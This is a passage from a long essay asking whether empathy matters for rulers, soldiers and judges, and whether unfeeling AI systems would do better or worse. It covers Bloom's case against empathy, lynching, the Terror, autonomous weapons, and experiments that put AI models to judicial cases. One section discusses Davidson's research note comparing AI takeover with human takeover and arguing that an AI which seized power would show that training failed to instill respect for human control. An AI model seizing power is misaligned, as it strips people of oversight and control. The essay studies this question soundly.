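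Prinz grants that seeing a friend's distress may be how you discover that your remark was cruel. But he adds that the friend could simply tell you, and that you could regret the remark without sharing her distress. Governments also learn about suffering from complaints, inspections and death records. Officials can learn from a register that babies in one district die twice as often as babies in the next, which they could not learn by feeling for the babies they happen to meet.

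But someone has to decide to keep the register and to care about what it records. Prisoners, small children and people with severe dementia may be unable to complain, and a government that doesn't care about them has little reason to check on them. Emotional empathy is one way to start caring, but it is biased because it works best for people who resemble those in power. The stronger form of this defence therefore rests on compassion rather than emotional empathy.

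### How much of this applies to compassion?

Bloom thinks his criticisms of empathy don't apply to compassion, because compassion can extend to more people. He says it would be odd to claim to feel the pain of millions of malaria victims, but normal to feel compassion for them. The queue experiment is one reason to doubt this. *Compassion Fade* (2014) describes another, an experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov in which people reported more distress and compassion for one identified sick child than for a group of eight. A later attempt to repeat the experiment with 1,835 Americans found no such difference, so the evidence that compassion shrinks as the number of people in need grows is also shaky.

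Research on unusually generous people is more favourable to empathy. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law and colleagues (2026) compared 119 effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 members of the public. The effective altruists tended to be better at reasoning and the organ donors had more empathy, but each ability was independently associated with fairer and more effective helping. If empathy always led people to favour those close to them and small groups over larger ones, the most empathetic participants should have helped less fairly and effectively. However, the researchers did not change anyone's empathy, so another trait could explain why more empathetic people were also fairer.

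*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) reports a study in which effective altruists made 16 choices between giving money to a high-impact cause, such as saving lives, and a lower-impact one. Those whose moral concern extended to a wider range of beings gave more to the high-impact causes, but those who agreed more strongly with the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally did not.

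These results fit the view that compassion should give officials a reason to help everyone affected, while rules and arithmetic decide who gets what. Even without the identifiable victim effect, there is reasonably good evidence against letting feelings for particular people decide a queue or a budget. But that evidence doesn't show that officials would allocate better if they cared about nobody. An official who cared about nobody could work out that screening saves six times as many lives as Anna's treatment and still spend the £1 million on something else, such as new offices.

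## Has empathy helped to cause atrocities?

The usual reply to the empathy objection includes the historical claim that feeling for victims has helped to cause wars, lynchings and massacres. If that is true, a ruler that felt nothing would lack one motive for atrocity. There is plenty of evidence that people who want violence point to the suffering of victims, but it is much harder to show that the feelings this arouses lead to violence that would not have happened anyway.

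### How sympathy can turn into violence

Adam Smith noticed in 1759 that sympathy can make people want revenge. When we see someone harmed, he wrote, we share their anger and are glad to see them hit back. If the victim has died, we imagine the anger they would have felt. Paul Bloom's argument builds on Smith's.

1. People hear about particular victims on their own side and imagine what they suffered.
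2. They share some of that pain and become angry with whoever seems to have caused it.
3. The anger spreads from the culprit to the group he belongs to.
4. Violence against the group then feels like justice, so decent people can support it.
5. The suffering that this violence will cause lies in the future and falls on strangers, so it does little to hold them back.

In a 2015 essay for The Atlantic, Bloom wrote that avenging victims seems vivid to people while the costs of a war "remain abstract and statistical". He said he himself would feel some satisfaction if someone wiped out the leaders of Islamic State, although he didn't feel threatened by them or think of them as vermin. In a 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council, he called empathy for victims "one engine for atrocity" and accepted that hatred and dehumanisation also play a part.

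Bloom tested part of the argument with his student Nick Stagnaro. They told people about an imaginary atrocity in which kidnappers tortured and killed journalists, and asked how the American government should respond. The options ran from doing nothing to a ground invasion. Bloom told Kirkpatrick (2016), in an interview for Guernica magazine, that people who scored higher on a standard empathy test wanted harsher retaliation. But the researchers measured empathy without changing it, so some other trait could explain the result.

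Anneke Buffone and Michael Poulin came closer to showing a cause in 2014. Their participants read about a student competing for a small cash prize, then chose how much painfully hot sauce her opponent would have to taste. They chose more when the student was distressed about money, even though the opponent had done nothing to her. People may therefore hurt someone on a victim's behalf even when there is no culprit to blame. But making someone taste hot sauce is far milder than taking part in a massacre, and neither experiment tested whether anger spreads from one person to a whole group.

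Bloom also says that dozens of studies have found no connection between low empathy and aggression. This supports him against the view that anyone with little empathy is dangerous, but it also suggests that empathetic people aren't much more violent than others. Bloom could answer that a story about a victim can arouse strong feelings even in people with average empathy. That is plausible, and to test it, we have to look at cases where such stories came before violence.

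### Lynching in the American South

White mobs in the American South lynched thousands of black people between the 1860s and the mid-twentieth century. Bloom says that stories of black men assaulting white women often sparked these lynchings. The philosopher Kathryn Norlock objected that this account repeats the killers' excuse, in *Against Lynching as a Case "Against Empathy"* (Blog of the APA, 2018).

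Norlock relies on Ida B. Wells, a black journalist who documented lynchings in the 1890s. Wells began investigating them after a mob in Memphis killed her friend Thomas Moss and two of his partners, whose grocery was taking customers from a white competitor. According to Norlock, only 16 per cent of the people lynched between 1889 and 1929 were accused of rape. Mobs killed others for succeeding in business, buying land or trying to vote. She thinks the real purpose of lynching was to terrorise black people, and that the rape accusations also persuaded white women that they needed white men's protection.

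The 16 per cent figure does not rule out empathy as a motive, because mobs accused many other people of murder, and some mob members may have been grieving for the dead. Norlock's better argument is that white society showed little concern for raped women at other times. If pity for these women had driven the mobs, white men who raped white women should have been in similar danger, but they seldom were.

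Still, a pretext works only if it moves somebody, and a newspaper report that a woman had been attacked could have led people to join a mob, or kept their neighbours quiet, even if the men who organised the mob cared nothing for her. So empathy may have increased support for some lynchings, but the evidence that it caused lynching in general is weak. White supremacy better explains whom the mobs chose and why they also killed when no woman had accused anyone. Norlock wants people to feel *more* empathy when they think about lynching, and to direct it at the people the mobs tortured and killed.

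### The Kuwaiti incubators

In October 1990, two months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a fifteen-year-old girl called Nayirah told a group of American congressmen that she had seen Iraqi soldiers take babies out of hospital incubators and leave them on the floor to die. President George H. W. Bush repeated the story, and several senators cited it before the Senate voted 52 to 47 in January 1991 to authorise war. A year later, the journalist John MacArthur revealed that Nayirah was the daughter of Kuwait's ambassador in Washington. A public relations firm had helped arrange her testimony for a group that the Kuwaiti government funded. Investigators who went to Kuwait after the war found no good evidence for her story.

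People who wanted a war paid professionals to make Americans feel for the victims, and presumably thought that this would work. It is less clear whether it did. The resolution would have failed if three senators had changed sides, so even a small effect could have been decisive. But senators who quoted the story may already have made up their minds. Bush had sent hundreds of thousands of troops to the Gulf, and later wrote that he would have gone to war without Congress's approval. The political scientist John Mueller found from polls that public support for war changed little in the months before it began.

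Many people also think it was right to free Kuwait. If they are right, the false story helped a just war. Bloom is not a pacifist, and he agrees that the suffering of innocent people can be a good reason to act. In the interview with Kirkpatrick, he objects that empathy puts "too much weight on the scale in favor of war".

One of Bloom's other examples suggests that empathy's influence is not always large. He points out that Barack Obama drew attention to the victims of chemical weapons when he wanted to bomb Syria in 2013. The appeal failed. Americans could watch videos of dying children, but most opposed air strikes, and neither house of Congress voted to approve any. After long wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, Americans had a concrete sense of the harm another war could do.

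Empathy can also encourage atrocities when it brings aid to the places where they happen. In the Carnegie Council talk, Bloom repeats the journalist Linda Polman's account of warlords in Sierra Leone, who said that they cut off children's limbs because foreign aid came only to places with atrocities. This would be different from empathy causing violence through anger, since the people who feel for the children are not the ones who hurt them. But the warlords had an obvious reason to blame foreigners, and rebels there had also cut off people's hands in 1996 to stop them voting, which had nothing to do with aid.

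### Robespierre's pity

The political theorist Hannah Arendt blamed pity for much of the cruelty of the French Revolution. In *On Revolution* (1963), she distinguishes pity, which is sorrow felt from a distance for a whole class of people, from compassion, which is being struck by one particular person's suffering as if it were contagious. Compassion in this sense is close to emotional empathy. Maximilien Robespierre, who led the revolutionary government during the Terror of 1793–94, pitied the poor of France as a mass. Arendt thought this pity had no limit and made him insensitive to the actual people in front of him. She quotes a petition urging the revolutionary parliament to be inhuman out of pity and love for humanity.

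Robespierre's speeches partly support her. He had called for the abolition of the death penalty in 1791, so he does not seem to have had a taste for killing. In November 1792, when opponents condemned the massacre of more than a thousand prisoners in Paris, he told them to keep some of their tears for the many patriots whom tyrants had killed, and said he was suspicious of people who wept almost entirely for the enemies of liberty. This closely resembles the argument Bloom describes, which involves victims on one's own side, a guilty party and violence that feels like justice.

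It is good evidence of how Robespierre defended the killing, but weaker evidence of what caused the killing. France was at war with most of its neighbours and had a civil war at home. In 1935 the historian Donald Greer counted the Terror's death sentences and found that about seven in ten came from the regions of the west and south-east where the revolts were. If pity for the poor had been the main cause, there would be no reason for the executions to follow the fighting so closely, so fear of defeat is a better explanation.

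Arendt's account is also awkward for Bloom. He prefers a distanced concern for large numbers of people to sharing the pain of one, but Arendt condemns the same kind of concern in Robespierre. Bloom would say that Robespierre lacked the reasoning that should go with it. But Robespierre reasoned constantly, and a ruler who is sure of acting for millions can always find a reason to sacrifice a few thousand. An AI that aimed at humanity's good could make the same mistake, whether or not it felt anything.

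### Atrocities without fellow-feeling

Most explanations of genocide point to a lack of empathy. On this view, killers must first stop seeing their victims as human, and propaganda helps them do so. Nazi films compared Jews to rats, and a Rwandan radio station called Tutsis cockroaches in 1994. Philosophy Talk's *The Psychology of Cruelty* (2018), a radio discussion with Bloom, raises the possibility that some cruelty instead depends on recognising that the victim is human. When the Nazis took over Vienna in 1938, crowds jeered as Jews scrubbed the pavements on their knees, a humiliation that would have had little point if the crowds had not seen them as human.

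Tage Rai, Piercarlo Valdesolo and Jesse Graham found a way to reconcile these observations in experiments they published in 2017. Thinking of people as less than human made participants more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm them because they deserved it. Someone who wants revenge needs a victim who can understand that he is being punished, but indifference to the victim is enough for someone who wants his land. A machine without feeling might never want revenge, but critics expect it to be indifferent.

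Arendt's other famous example, Adolf Eichmann, seems to show where indifference leads, though her picture of him may be misleading. Eichmann organised the trains that took Jews to the death camps. *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (1963), her report on his trial, describes an ambitious official with no special hatred of Jews, who could not look at anything from another person's point of view. He complained to his Israeli interrogator, a Jewish refugee from Germany, that the SS had been unfair not to promote him further, and apparently expected sympathy. This was a failure of cognitive empathy at least as much as of feeling. But the philosopher Bettina Stangneth later studied interviews that Eichmann gave to a Nazi sympathiser in Argentina in the 1950s, in which he regretted not having killed more Jews.

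The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that modern bureaucracy divides a killing into small tasks, such as compiling a list or booking a train. The people who do these tasks never see a victim and judge themselves by how well they do their own part. This argument does not depend on Eichmann's character. Max Weber's ideal official, who works without anger or partiality, is well suited to such work. Bauman's best evidence was Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give a man what they believed were electric shocks. About 65 per cent went on to the highest voltage when the man was in another room, but only 30 per cent did when they had to hold his hand on the shock plate.

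Distance therefore makes cruelty easier, but closeness does little to prevent it. German units and their helpers shot more than a million Jews at close range. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), Christopher Browning describes a battalion of middle-aged reserve policemen whose commander, Major Trapp, sent them to shoot the Jews of the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Trapp wept over the order and said that any older man who did not feel up to the task could step aside. About a dozen of nearly 500 did so at once and others slipped away during the day, but the rest shot about 1,500 people.

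Trapp's tears saved nobody, but the Nazi leadership did treat such feelings as a problem. It turned to gas partly out of concern for the nerves of the men who did the shooting. Some of what those men felt was probably disgust rather than pity. Even so, a regime that has to change its methods because killing distresses its own men has met some resistance, which it would not meet if unfeeling machines did the killing.

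### Would robots commit fewer war crimes?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin, who did research for the US Army, thought that removing emotion from the battlefield would save civilians. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he bases this partly on a 2006 survey by the Army's Surgeon General of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10 per cent admitted to mistreating noncombatants, by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and well over a third of each group would have allowed torture in some circumstances. In addition, 45 per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person.

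In the survey, troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels, and ethical violations were also more common among troops who had lost a member of their team. This is some of the best evidence for Bloom's mechanism, because it concerns real violence, and a soldier who loses a friend has a victim on his own side to avenge. But such soldiers have usually also seen more fighting and had more reason to be afraid, so the survey results cannot separate the effects of grief from those of fear and exhaustion.

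A robot would not grieve or panic, and Arkin adds that it need not protect itself. It could wait to be sure that a figure in a doorway was armed, where a frightened soldier might shoot first. Robots could also report crimes by the humans fighting beside them. Arkin never said that the robots of his day could do this, and in *Ethical robots in warfare* (2009) he calls "ultimately" the key word in his thesis. He restated his case in The World (2013), arguing that in many cases battles had become too fast for people to make fully informed decisions about killing.

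Human Rights Watch replied that a soldier's feelings also save lives. Human Rights Watch (2012) warned that fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision, could not show compassion, and that autocrats could turn them on their own people. The group's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) concedes Arkin's point that such weapons would not act from fear or anger, but says they would also lack people's natural reluctance to kill. It grants that soldiers and police sometimes commit terrible abuses. It also grants that the right to life does not require compassion as such, but says compassion matters because it helps people use no more force than they need.

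Arkin's evidence partly supports this reply. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15 per cent of a group of American soldiers in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, although 80 per cent had the chance. If that is true, the inhibition against killing is very strong. But historians have found little sign that Marshall collected the data to support his figure, so soldiers known to have refused are safer evidence. In Petrograd in February 1917, troops who had fired on a crowd one day mutinied the next morning, and the Tsar fell within a week. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. Other commanders obeyed, and their troops killed at least hundreds of people.

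Compassion sometimes stops a massacre, but a ruler can often find someone else to carry it out, and with robots he would not need to. That danger comes more from the robots' obedience than from their lack of feeling, because a robot that refused every unlawful order would protect a crowd better than most armies have. This would work only if the ruler could not reprogram the robot, and few governments would buy such a weapon.

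Arkin also lists reasons why people kill civilians in war, and says that these ways of thinking are alien to artificial intelligence. His list includes revenge and the pleasure of power, but also killing because it helps to win the war, killing people who might become fighters later, and sacrificing some people for a greater good. The last three require no emotion, so a system that pursues a goal could arrive at them by calculation. It would need some other reason not to act on them.

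Campaigners against these weapons now talk less about compassion and more about control. In a September 2026 statement to a group of government experts, Bonnie Docherty asked states to keep human judgement and control over the use of force and to ban systems that target people, but did not mention compassion (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Campaigners also object to what Stop Killer Robots calls digital dehumanisation, in which a system reduces people to data and then acts on the data (*Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanisation*, 2022). This objection is about dignity, and it would still apply if the machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

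Having a human in charge does not guarantee that compassion has any effect. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) discusses systems that recommend targets for people to approve. American forces reportedly used such systems in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. An officer who must approve targets very quickly has little time to think about who is in the building, and may trust the machine too much to ask. His position is like that of Bauman's clerk. Human Rights Watch also answers Arkin's point about speed by arguing that armies that choose to fight faster cannot use the shortage of time as an excuse for taking fewer precautions.

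Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned on 12 November that civilians would be dangerously exposed if states failed to act at that month's review conference in Geneva. When the conference ended on 21 November, states had agreed to keep talking until 2028 but had not committed to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States, which want more freedom to develop autonomous weapons. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the International Committee of the Red Cross's blog on 3 December, calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

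### Would unfeeling rulers do less harm?

Even if empathy contributed to all the historical cases, it would not follow that unfeeling rulers would commit fewer atrocities. People with feelings have run every government, including those that committed massacres and those that abolished slavery or built hospitals, so there is no unfeeling government to compare them with. The historical record also underrepresents the atrocities that feeling prevented, because massacres leave graves and witnesses but there is usually no trace of an order that someone could not bring himself to give.

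Taking away feeling would remove reasons for restraint along with reasons for violence. If rebels in a province killed forty police officers, a human ruler who had met the widows might want to burn the rebels' villages. A machine would feel no such urge, but it might calculate that cutting off the province's food would end the revolt sooner than any other plan. A human ruler might reject that plan because he couldn't stand the thought of starving children.

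Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, makes a more careful comparison in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025). He asks whether it would be worse for an AI system to take over the world or for a human to do so using AI. He leans towards thinking that the human would be worse, though he calls the piece a rough research note.

Davidson expects AIs to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, because humans and AIs acquire their values differently. Evolution often rewarded people for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and ordinary life sometimes still does. Developers try to reward AI systems only for good behaviour, and they can watch a system far more closely than a society can watch its members.

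But an AI that seizes power is not a typical AI, which could reverse the result. Suppose we could score how good everyone's values are on a bell curve, with the average person at 0 and nearly all people between −2 and 2. AIs average 1, but their scores are three times as spread out because nobody can be sure how their training will turn out. If only those below −2 would seize power, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. AIs would then have better values than people on average, but the AIs that seized power would have worse values than the humans who did. These numbers are invented, but Davidson illustrates the problem with a similar graph.

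Davidson gives two reasons to think that the real situation is more favorable to AI. First, whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it respects laws and human control. A takeover would prove that training had failed to instill that respect, but the AI might still want broadly good things. Second, the humans who would seize power are unlikely to be typical. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and some might be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. But he notes that a dictator who was already secure and rich would have less reason to hurt people.

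Only the point about sadism and revenge resembles the historical reply to the empathy objection, and it is partly right. A ruler who wants people to suffer could do worse things to them than one who doesn't care. But a machine could retaliate without anger, because it might carry out a threat to make people believe the next one. An indifferent AI might also let everyone die while it pursued some other aim, which most people would consider little better than rule by a cruel dictator.

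Davidson's conclusion also depends on AIs having aims that people would recognise and mostly approve of. In early 2025 he based this assumption partly on how kind and honest chatbots seemed. He admits that it may be too optimistic, because developers increasingly train systems by automatically rewarding success at tasks such as writing software. He worries that this training could give AIs drives to make progress and avoid wasting effort, which would be of little value to anyone if such an AI ruled the world.

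The comparison also leaves out elected governments. Davidson compares two kinds of takeover, and in both the ruler has already overcome every law and institution that might have stopped it. A country deciding whether to hand power to an AI has other choices, including a government of ordinary people whom voters can remove. Those people feel anger and pity like everyone else, but courts, opponents and the next election can restrain them when pity does not.

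## What does compassion add when officials apply rules?

Most people deal with government through officials who apply rules, such as a clerk who stops a benefit or a judge who decides an appeal. Courts and elections limit what these officials can do, so the empathy objection here is mainly about discretion. Its supporters claim that an official who cares about claimants will notice and act when a rule produces a result nobody wanted, and that a machine will not. Official inquiries into two benefits scandals and experiments on judges provide some evidence about whether this is true.

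### Equity and mercy

Aristotle explained in *Nicomachean Ethics* why even good rules give wrong results in some cases. Legislators have to write in general terms, so they write for the usual case and eventually a case arises that they didn't foresee. He called the remedy *equity*, which means correcting the law where its generality makes it go wrong. The judge should decide as the legislator would have if he had known about the case. Aristotle compared this to the soft lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

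Aristotle's *Rhetoric* gives the example of a law that punishes wounding with an iron instrument. A man who happens to be wearing an iron ring hits someone with his hand. The law's wording covers him, but the legislators were thinking of weapons. To see this, a judge has to know the law's purpose and notice that the ring is irrelevant to it. She doesn't have to feel sorry for the man, and she may even think he is a thug.

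*Mercy* is different because the person deserves the penalty. Seneca, who wrote *On Mercy* for the young emperor Nero, described it as a superior's leniency towards an inferior in setting a punishment. Suppose two drivers are fined for parking in an ambulance bay. One was carrying a man with a heart attack into the hospital, and an official should cancel her fine on grounds of equity, since the bay exists to get sick people inside quickly. The other was too lazy to walk from the car park, but she lost her job the next day and cannot pay. The law's purpose doesn't excuse her, so an official could cancel her fine only out of mercy.

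A machine that understood what laws are for could be good at equity without caring about anyone. Compassion might still help indirectly. An official has to suspect that a rule has gone wrong before she asks what it is for, and for many people the sight of someone in distress prompts that suspicion. Mercy depends more directly on a motive, because an official who shows no mercy has made no mistake about the law.

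### The American dispute over judicial empathy

In May 2009 President Barack Obama said he wanted a new Supreme Court justice with empathy, which he described as "understanding and identifying with people's hopes and struggles". Critics thought he was inviting judges to take sides. Senator Charles Grassley said the most critical qualification was the capacity to set one's feelings aside. The law professor Steven Calabresi had already complained that Obama wanted to tear off Justice's blindfold. Obama's nominees then agreed with the critics. Sonia Sotomayor told the Senate that the law, not the heart, compels conclusions in cases, and Elena Kagan said a year later that "it's law all the way down".

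*Heart Versus Head* (Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie, 2015) collected these statements and found few judges who disagreed. The main exception was Justice William Brennan, who attributed one of his best-known opinions, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), to his empathy for people on welfare. That ruling required officials to give claimants a hearing before stopping their benefits.

Two law professors defended Obama. Susan Bandes argued in 2009 that empathy helps a judge understand the people in a case but doesn't determine who should win. In her view, judges already empathise with people whose lives resemble their own, so habitually that they mistake it for neutrality. Thomas Colby argued in 2012 that judges cannot apply much of the law without empathy. To decide whether a search was excessive, for example, a court has to know what it was like for the person searched. In 2009 the Supreme Court heard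 the case of Savana Redding, whose school had strip-searched her for painkillers when she was thirteen. At the hearing, one justice compared this to changing for gym. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, then the only woman on the court, later remarked that her colleagues had never been a thirteen-year-old girl. The court ruled that the search was unconstitutional.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bandes and Colby mostly use "empathy" to mean cognitive empathy, while Grassley was worried about judges who favour the people they feel for. Grassley could have accepted a judge who worked out how humiliating the search was and then applied the law. Colby's argument is also compatible with a machine judge that can work this out, unless understanding humiliation requires having felt it. Grassley's fear raises a separate factual question about how much judges' feelings affect their rulings.

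### The father and the hired killer

Between 2008 and 2013, Wistrich and colleagues gave hypothetical cases to about 1,800 judges at training events, without telling them what the research was about. In one case, a Peruvian man had pasted a forged American visa into his genuine passport, and 508 judges had to decide whether this counted as forging an identification document. Half of them read that a drug cartel had hired him to track down someone who had stolen from it. The others read that he was a father trying to earn money for his daughter's liver transplant. The legal question was identical, but 60 per cent ruled against the man hired by the cartel and 44 per cent against the father.

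The federal judges in this experiment also chose a sentence, and the law allows them to consider a defendant's motives at that stage, so they could have limited their sympathy to that decision. They did give the father less time in prison, but sympathy also seems to have changed how they read the statute.

Results in other cases were similar. In one, a man caught with marijuana had the doctor's statement that the law required, but he had obtained it only after his arrest. If he was dying of bone cancer, 84 per cent of judges dismissed the charge, compared with 54 per cent if he was a nineteen-year-old with mild seizures and a record of violence. Another case showed ordinary partiality rather than compassion. State judges set punitive damages for a man who had poisoned a lake, and the median award was $1 million if he lived in the judge's own state and $1.5 million if he lived in a neighbouring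 one.

These effects are limited. The visa case compared a desperate father with a cartel's killer, and the difference in rulings was still only 16 percentage points, so most judges would have ruled the same way for either man. The law in these cases was also unclear. Wistrich and colleagues conclude that feelings influence how judges use their discretion, but they found no sign that judges ignore clear law.

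### A war-crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting atrocities committed by an army he had supplied. The question was whether prosecutors had to prove that he directed his help specifically at the crimes. Half the judges received a precedent that supported the conviction, and half received one that supported overturning it. The general was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later joined a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal.

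The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, while the rates at which they upheld the two men's convictions differed by 45 per cent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's character. None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written reasons. In Spamann and Klöhn (2024), *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, the same researchers gave the case to 91 law students, who followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

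Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, then gave the case to GPT-4o, a large language model that OpenAI released in 2024. They ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. The differences they report between the model, the judges and the students imply these rates:

| Share who upheld the conviction | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precedent for conviction, sympathetic defendant | 100% | 40% | 91% |
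| Precedent for conviction, unsympathetic defendant | 96% | 100% | 92% |
| Precedent for reversal, sympathetic defendant | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Precedent for reversal, unsympathetic defendant | 72% | 88% | 61% |

GPT-4o was a *formalist*, meaning it decided by the law and ignored legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. But it still upheld about three quarters of the convictions when precedent favored reversing them, so it wasn't a strict formalist. Posner and Saran suspect it had learned from its training text that most appeals fail.

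The judges' sympathy shows up almost entirely in the first row, which represents only about ten people. The judges also upheld the sympathetic man's conviction twice as often when the precedent was in his favour as when it was against him. Neither law nor sympathy can explain that, and Posner and Saran attribute it to the small sample. His remorse may also have been relevant, because a judge could take it as a hint that he never meant to help the killers. This experiment is therefore weaker evidence that judges follow their feelings than the one with the father and the killer.

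Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. When they told it that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do the same, it mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation, wrote that this did not reduce the gravity of what he had done, and upheld the conviction. When they told it to reason as a *legal realist*, someone who thinks judges do and should look beyond the formal law, it reached the same result for policy reasons. The defendant's character made a difference only when they asked it to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of a judge. In that role, according to the paper, it was *more* likely to agree with the conviction when the defendant was sympathetic.

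Some newer models did favour the sympathetic defendant, including Llama 4 Scout and, in one of two settings, GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro did not. Whether a model ignores sympathy therefore varies from model to model, and a lack of feelings does not guarantee it. A model without feelings could still copy human favouritism from its training text.

### A car accident

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges a more ordinary case. A woman is severely injured while a friend is driving, and the court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Under Nebraska law she receives all of it, but Kansas law caps the award at $250,000. The judges had to decide which state's law applied. Some sat in Wyoming, where a firm rule points to the state where the accident happened. Others sat in South Dakota, where a looser standard points to the state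 with the closest connection to the case, which the researchers took to be the state where the woman and the driver both lived. The researchers also varied whether the woman or the driver was more sympathetic.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran ran the same case 200 times with GPT-5, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4o. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges reached it 52 per cent of the time. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges.

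If sympathy were the main reason judges depart from the law, these judges should have followed either the law or their sympathies, and they seem to have done neither. But the result doesn't show that sympathy had no effect. In Posner and Saran's reanalysis, the estimated effect of a sympathetic defendant was 21 percentage points in his favour, with a margin of error from 9 points against him to 52 points for him. Sixty-one judges divided among eight versions of a case are too few to tell a moderate effect from none.

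Under the law, the judges should have applied the cap in 46 per cent of cases, but they did so in only 31 per cent. Posner and Saran think that many of them considered it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation, whether or not they liked her. They call this a moral view, distinct from sympathy, but it could also be compassion. The experiment varied how likeable she was, but her injuries were the same in every version. A judge who cared about her suffering, and wasn't influenced by her job or her inheritance, would have behaved this way.

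Some of the judges' apparent errors may have been correct decisions. South Dakota's standard requires judges to weigh several connections, and Posner and Saran doubt that it always points to the state where both people live. The judges avoided the cap more often under that standard than under Wyoming's rule, so they may have been using discretion the law gave them. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap as unconstitutional.

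### Which is the better judge?

Posner and Saran don't regard their results as a victory for AI. In *Judge AI*, they argue that if GPT-4o is a better judge than the professionals, then so are law students, which they find absurd. Human judges bend rules that would produce bad outcomes, and Posner and Saran think this may help the law develop and keep the public's confidence. They end the later paper by asking, without answering, whether AI models are becoming better or worse than human judges.

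The comparison with students is less decisive than the paper suggests. Students may be worse than judges at questioning witnesses, managing a trial or seeing through a dishonest lawyer, and still be better at applying a precedent to agreed facts. An AI that reaches the same decisions as students is therefore not necessarily bad at applying precedent.

A better reason for doubt is that both experiments used cases in which the researchers had decided in advance what the law required. They measure how well a model follows the law when it has a clear answer and ignores what it should ignore. Neither includes a case like Aristotle's iron ring, in which the wording of a law produces a result that lawmakers never intended. GPT-5's perfect score is therefore very little evidence about equity.

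University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner gave three further reasons why AI is unlikely to replace judges. A model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. Judges also belong to a complicated system of courts and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. And models learn from published opinions, which give only the official story of how judges decide. The first reason applies to people as well, since none of the judges in the war-crimes experiment admitted to being influenced by the defendant's character. For a case that could go either way, Posner said he would want a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

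### Judges on AI judges

Several senior judges have made the empathy objection. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, wrote in June 2026 that AI lacks "an ability to empathise with human beings". He thinks that a judge's impressions and "moral and emotional response" matter as well as logic, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. The experiments suggest that this judgement version of the objection is partly right. Emotional responses do affect judges' decisions, but so do facts such as whether a polluter comes from the next state. Sumption would need to show that judges can have the useful responses without the unhelpful ones.

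*The AI fear keeping a Chief Justice up at night* (Neilson, 2026) reports that Peter Quinlan, the chief justice of Western Australia, fears AI could one day produce fairer and more predictable results than human judges. He still worries that the law will become unrecognisable if we separate it from the conscious experience that created and sustained it. His worry is close to the authority version of the objection because he grants that the machine's decisions might be better, but it concerns what would happen to the law over time. A legal system could guard against this by letting machines apply the law while people continued to make and revise it.

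The chief justice of Victoria, Richard Niall, takes a position between these two. He told a legal forum that AI "mimics" ethical human judgement without being equivalent to it, according to the Supreme Court of Victoria's *Victorian Justice Leaders AI Forum* (2026). But Victoria Law Foundation's *Law, trust and human judgement at the heart of justice* reports that he also thinks law, like medicine, needs empathy without partiality. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, accepts that AI will help to decide cases. He told an audience in Sydney in August that machines should decide them alone only if the parties give fully informed consent, according to Sinha's *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (2026).

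Zoe McCallum defended AI judges in a November 2026 essay for the legal blog Inforrm. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, summarises her case in *I would rather be judged by a robot* (2026). He says she argues that an AI understands the law completely, that the time of day doesn't affect its judgement, and that people are far more biased than it is. He replies that human judges sense countless details that they cannot name. He may be right, but the judges who ruled for the father probably couldn't have named what moved them either. A court of appeal cannot tell insight from prejudice if a judge cannot say what she is responding to.

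### Robodebt

The judges in these experiments at least looked at the case in front of them. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded money from welfare recipients, usually without any official checking whether they owed it.

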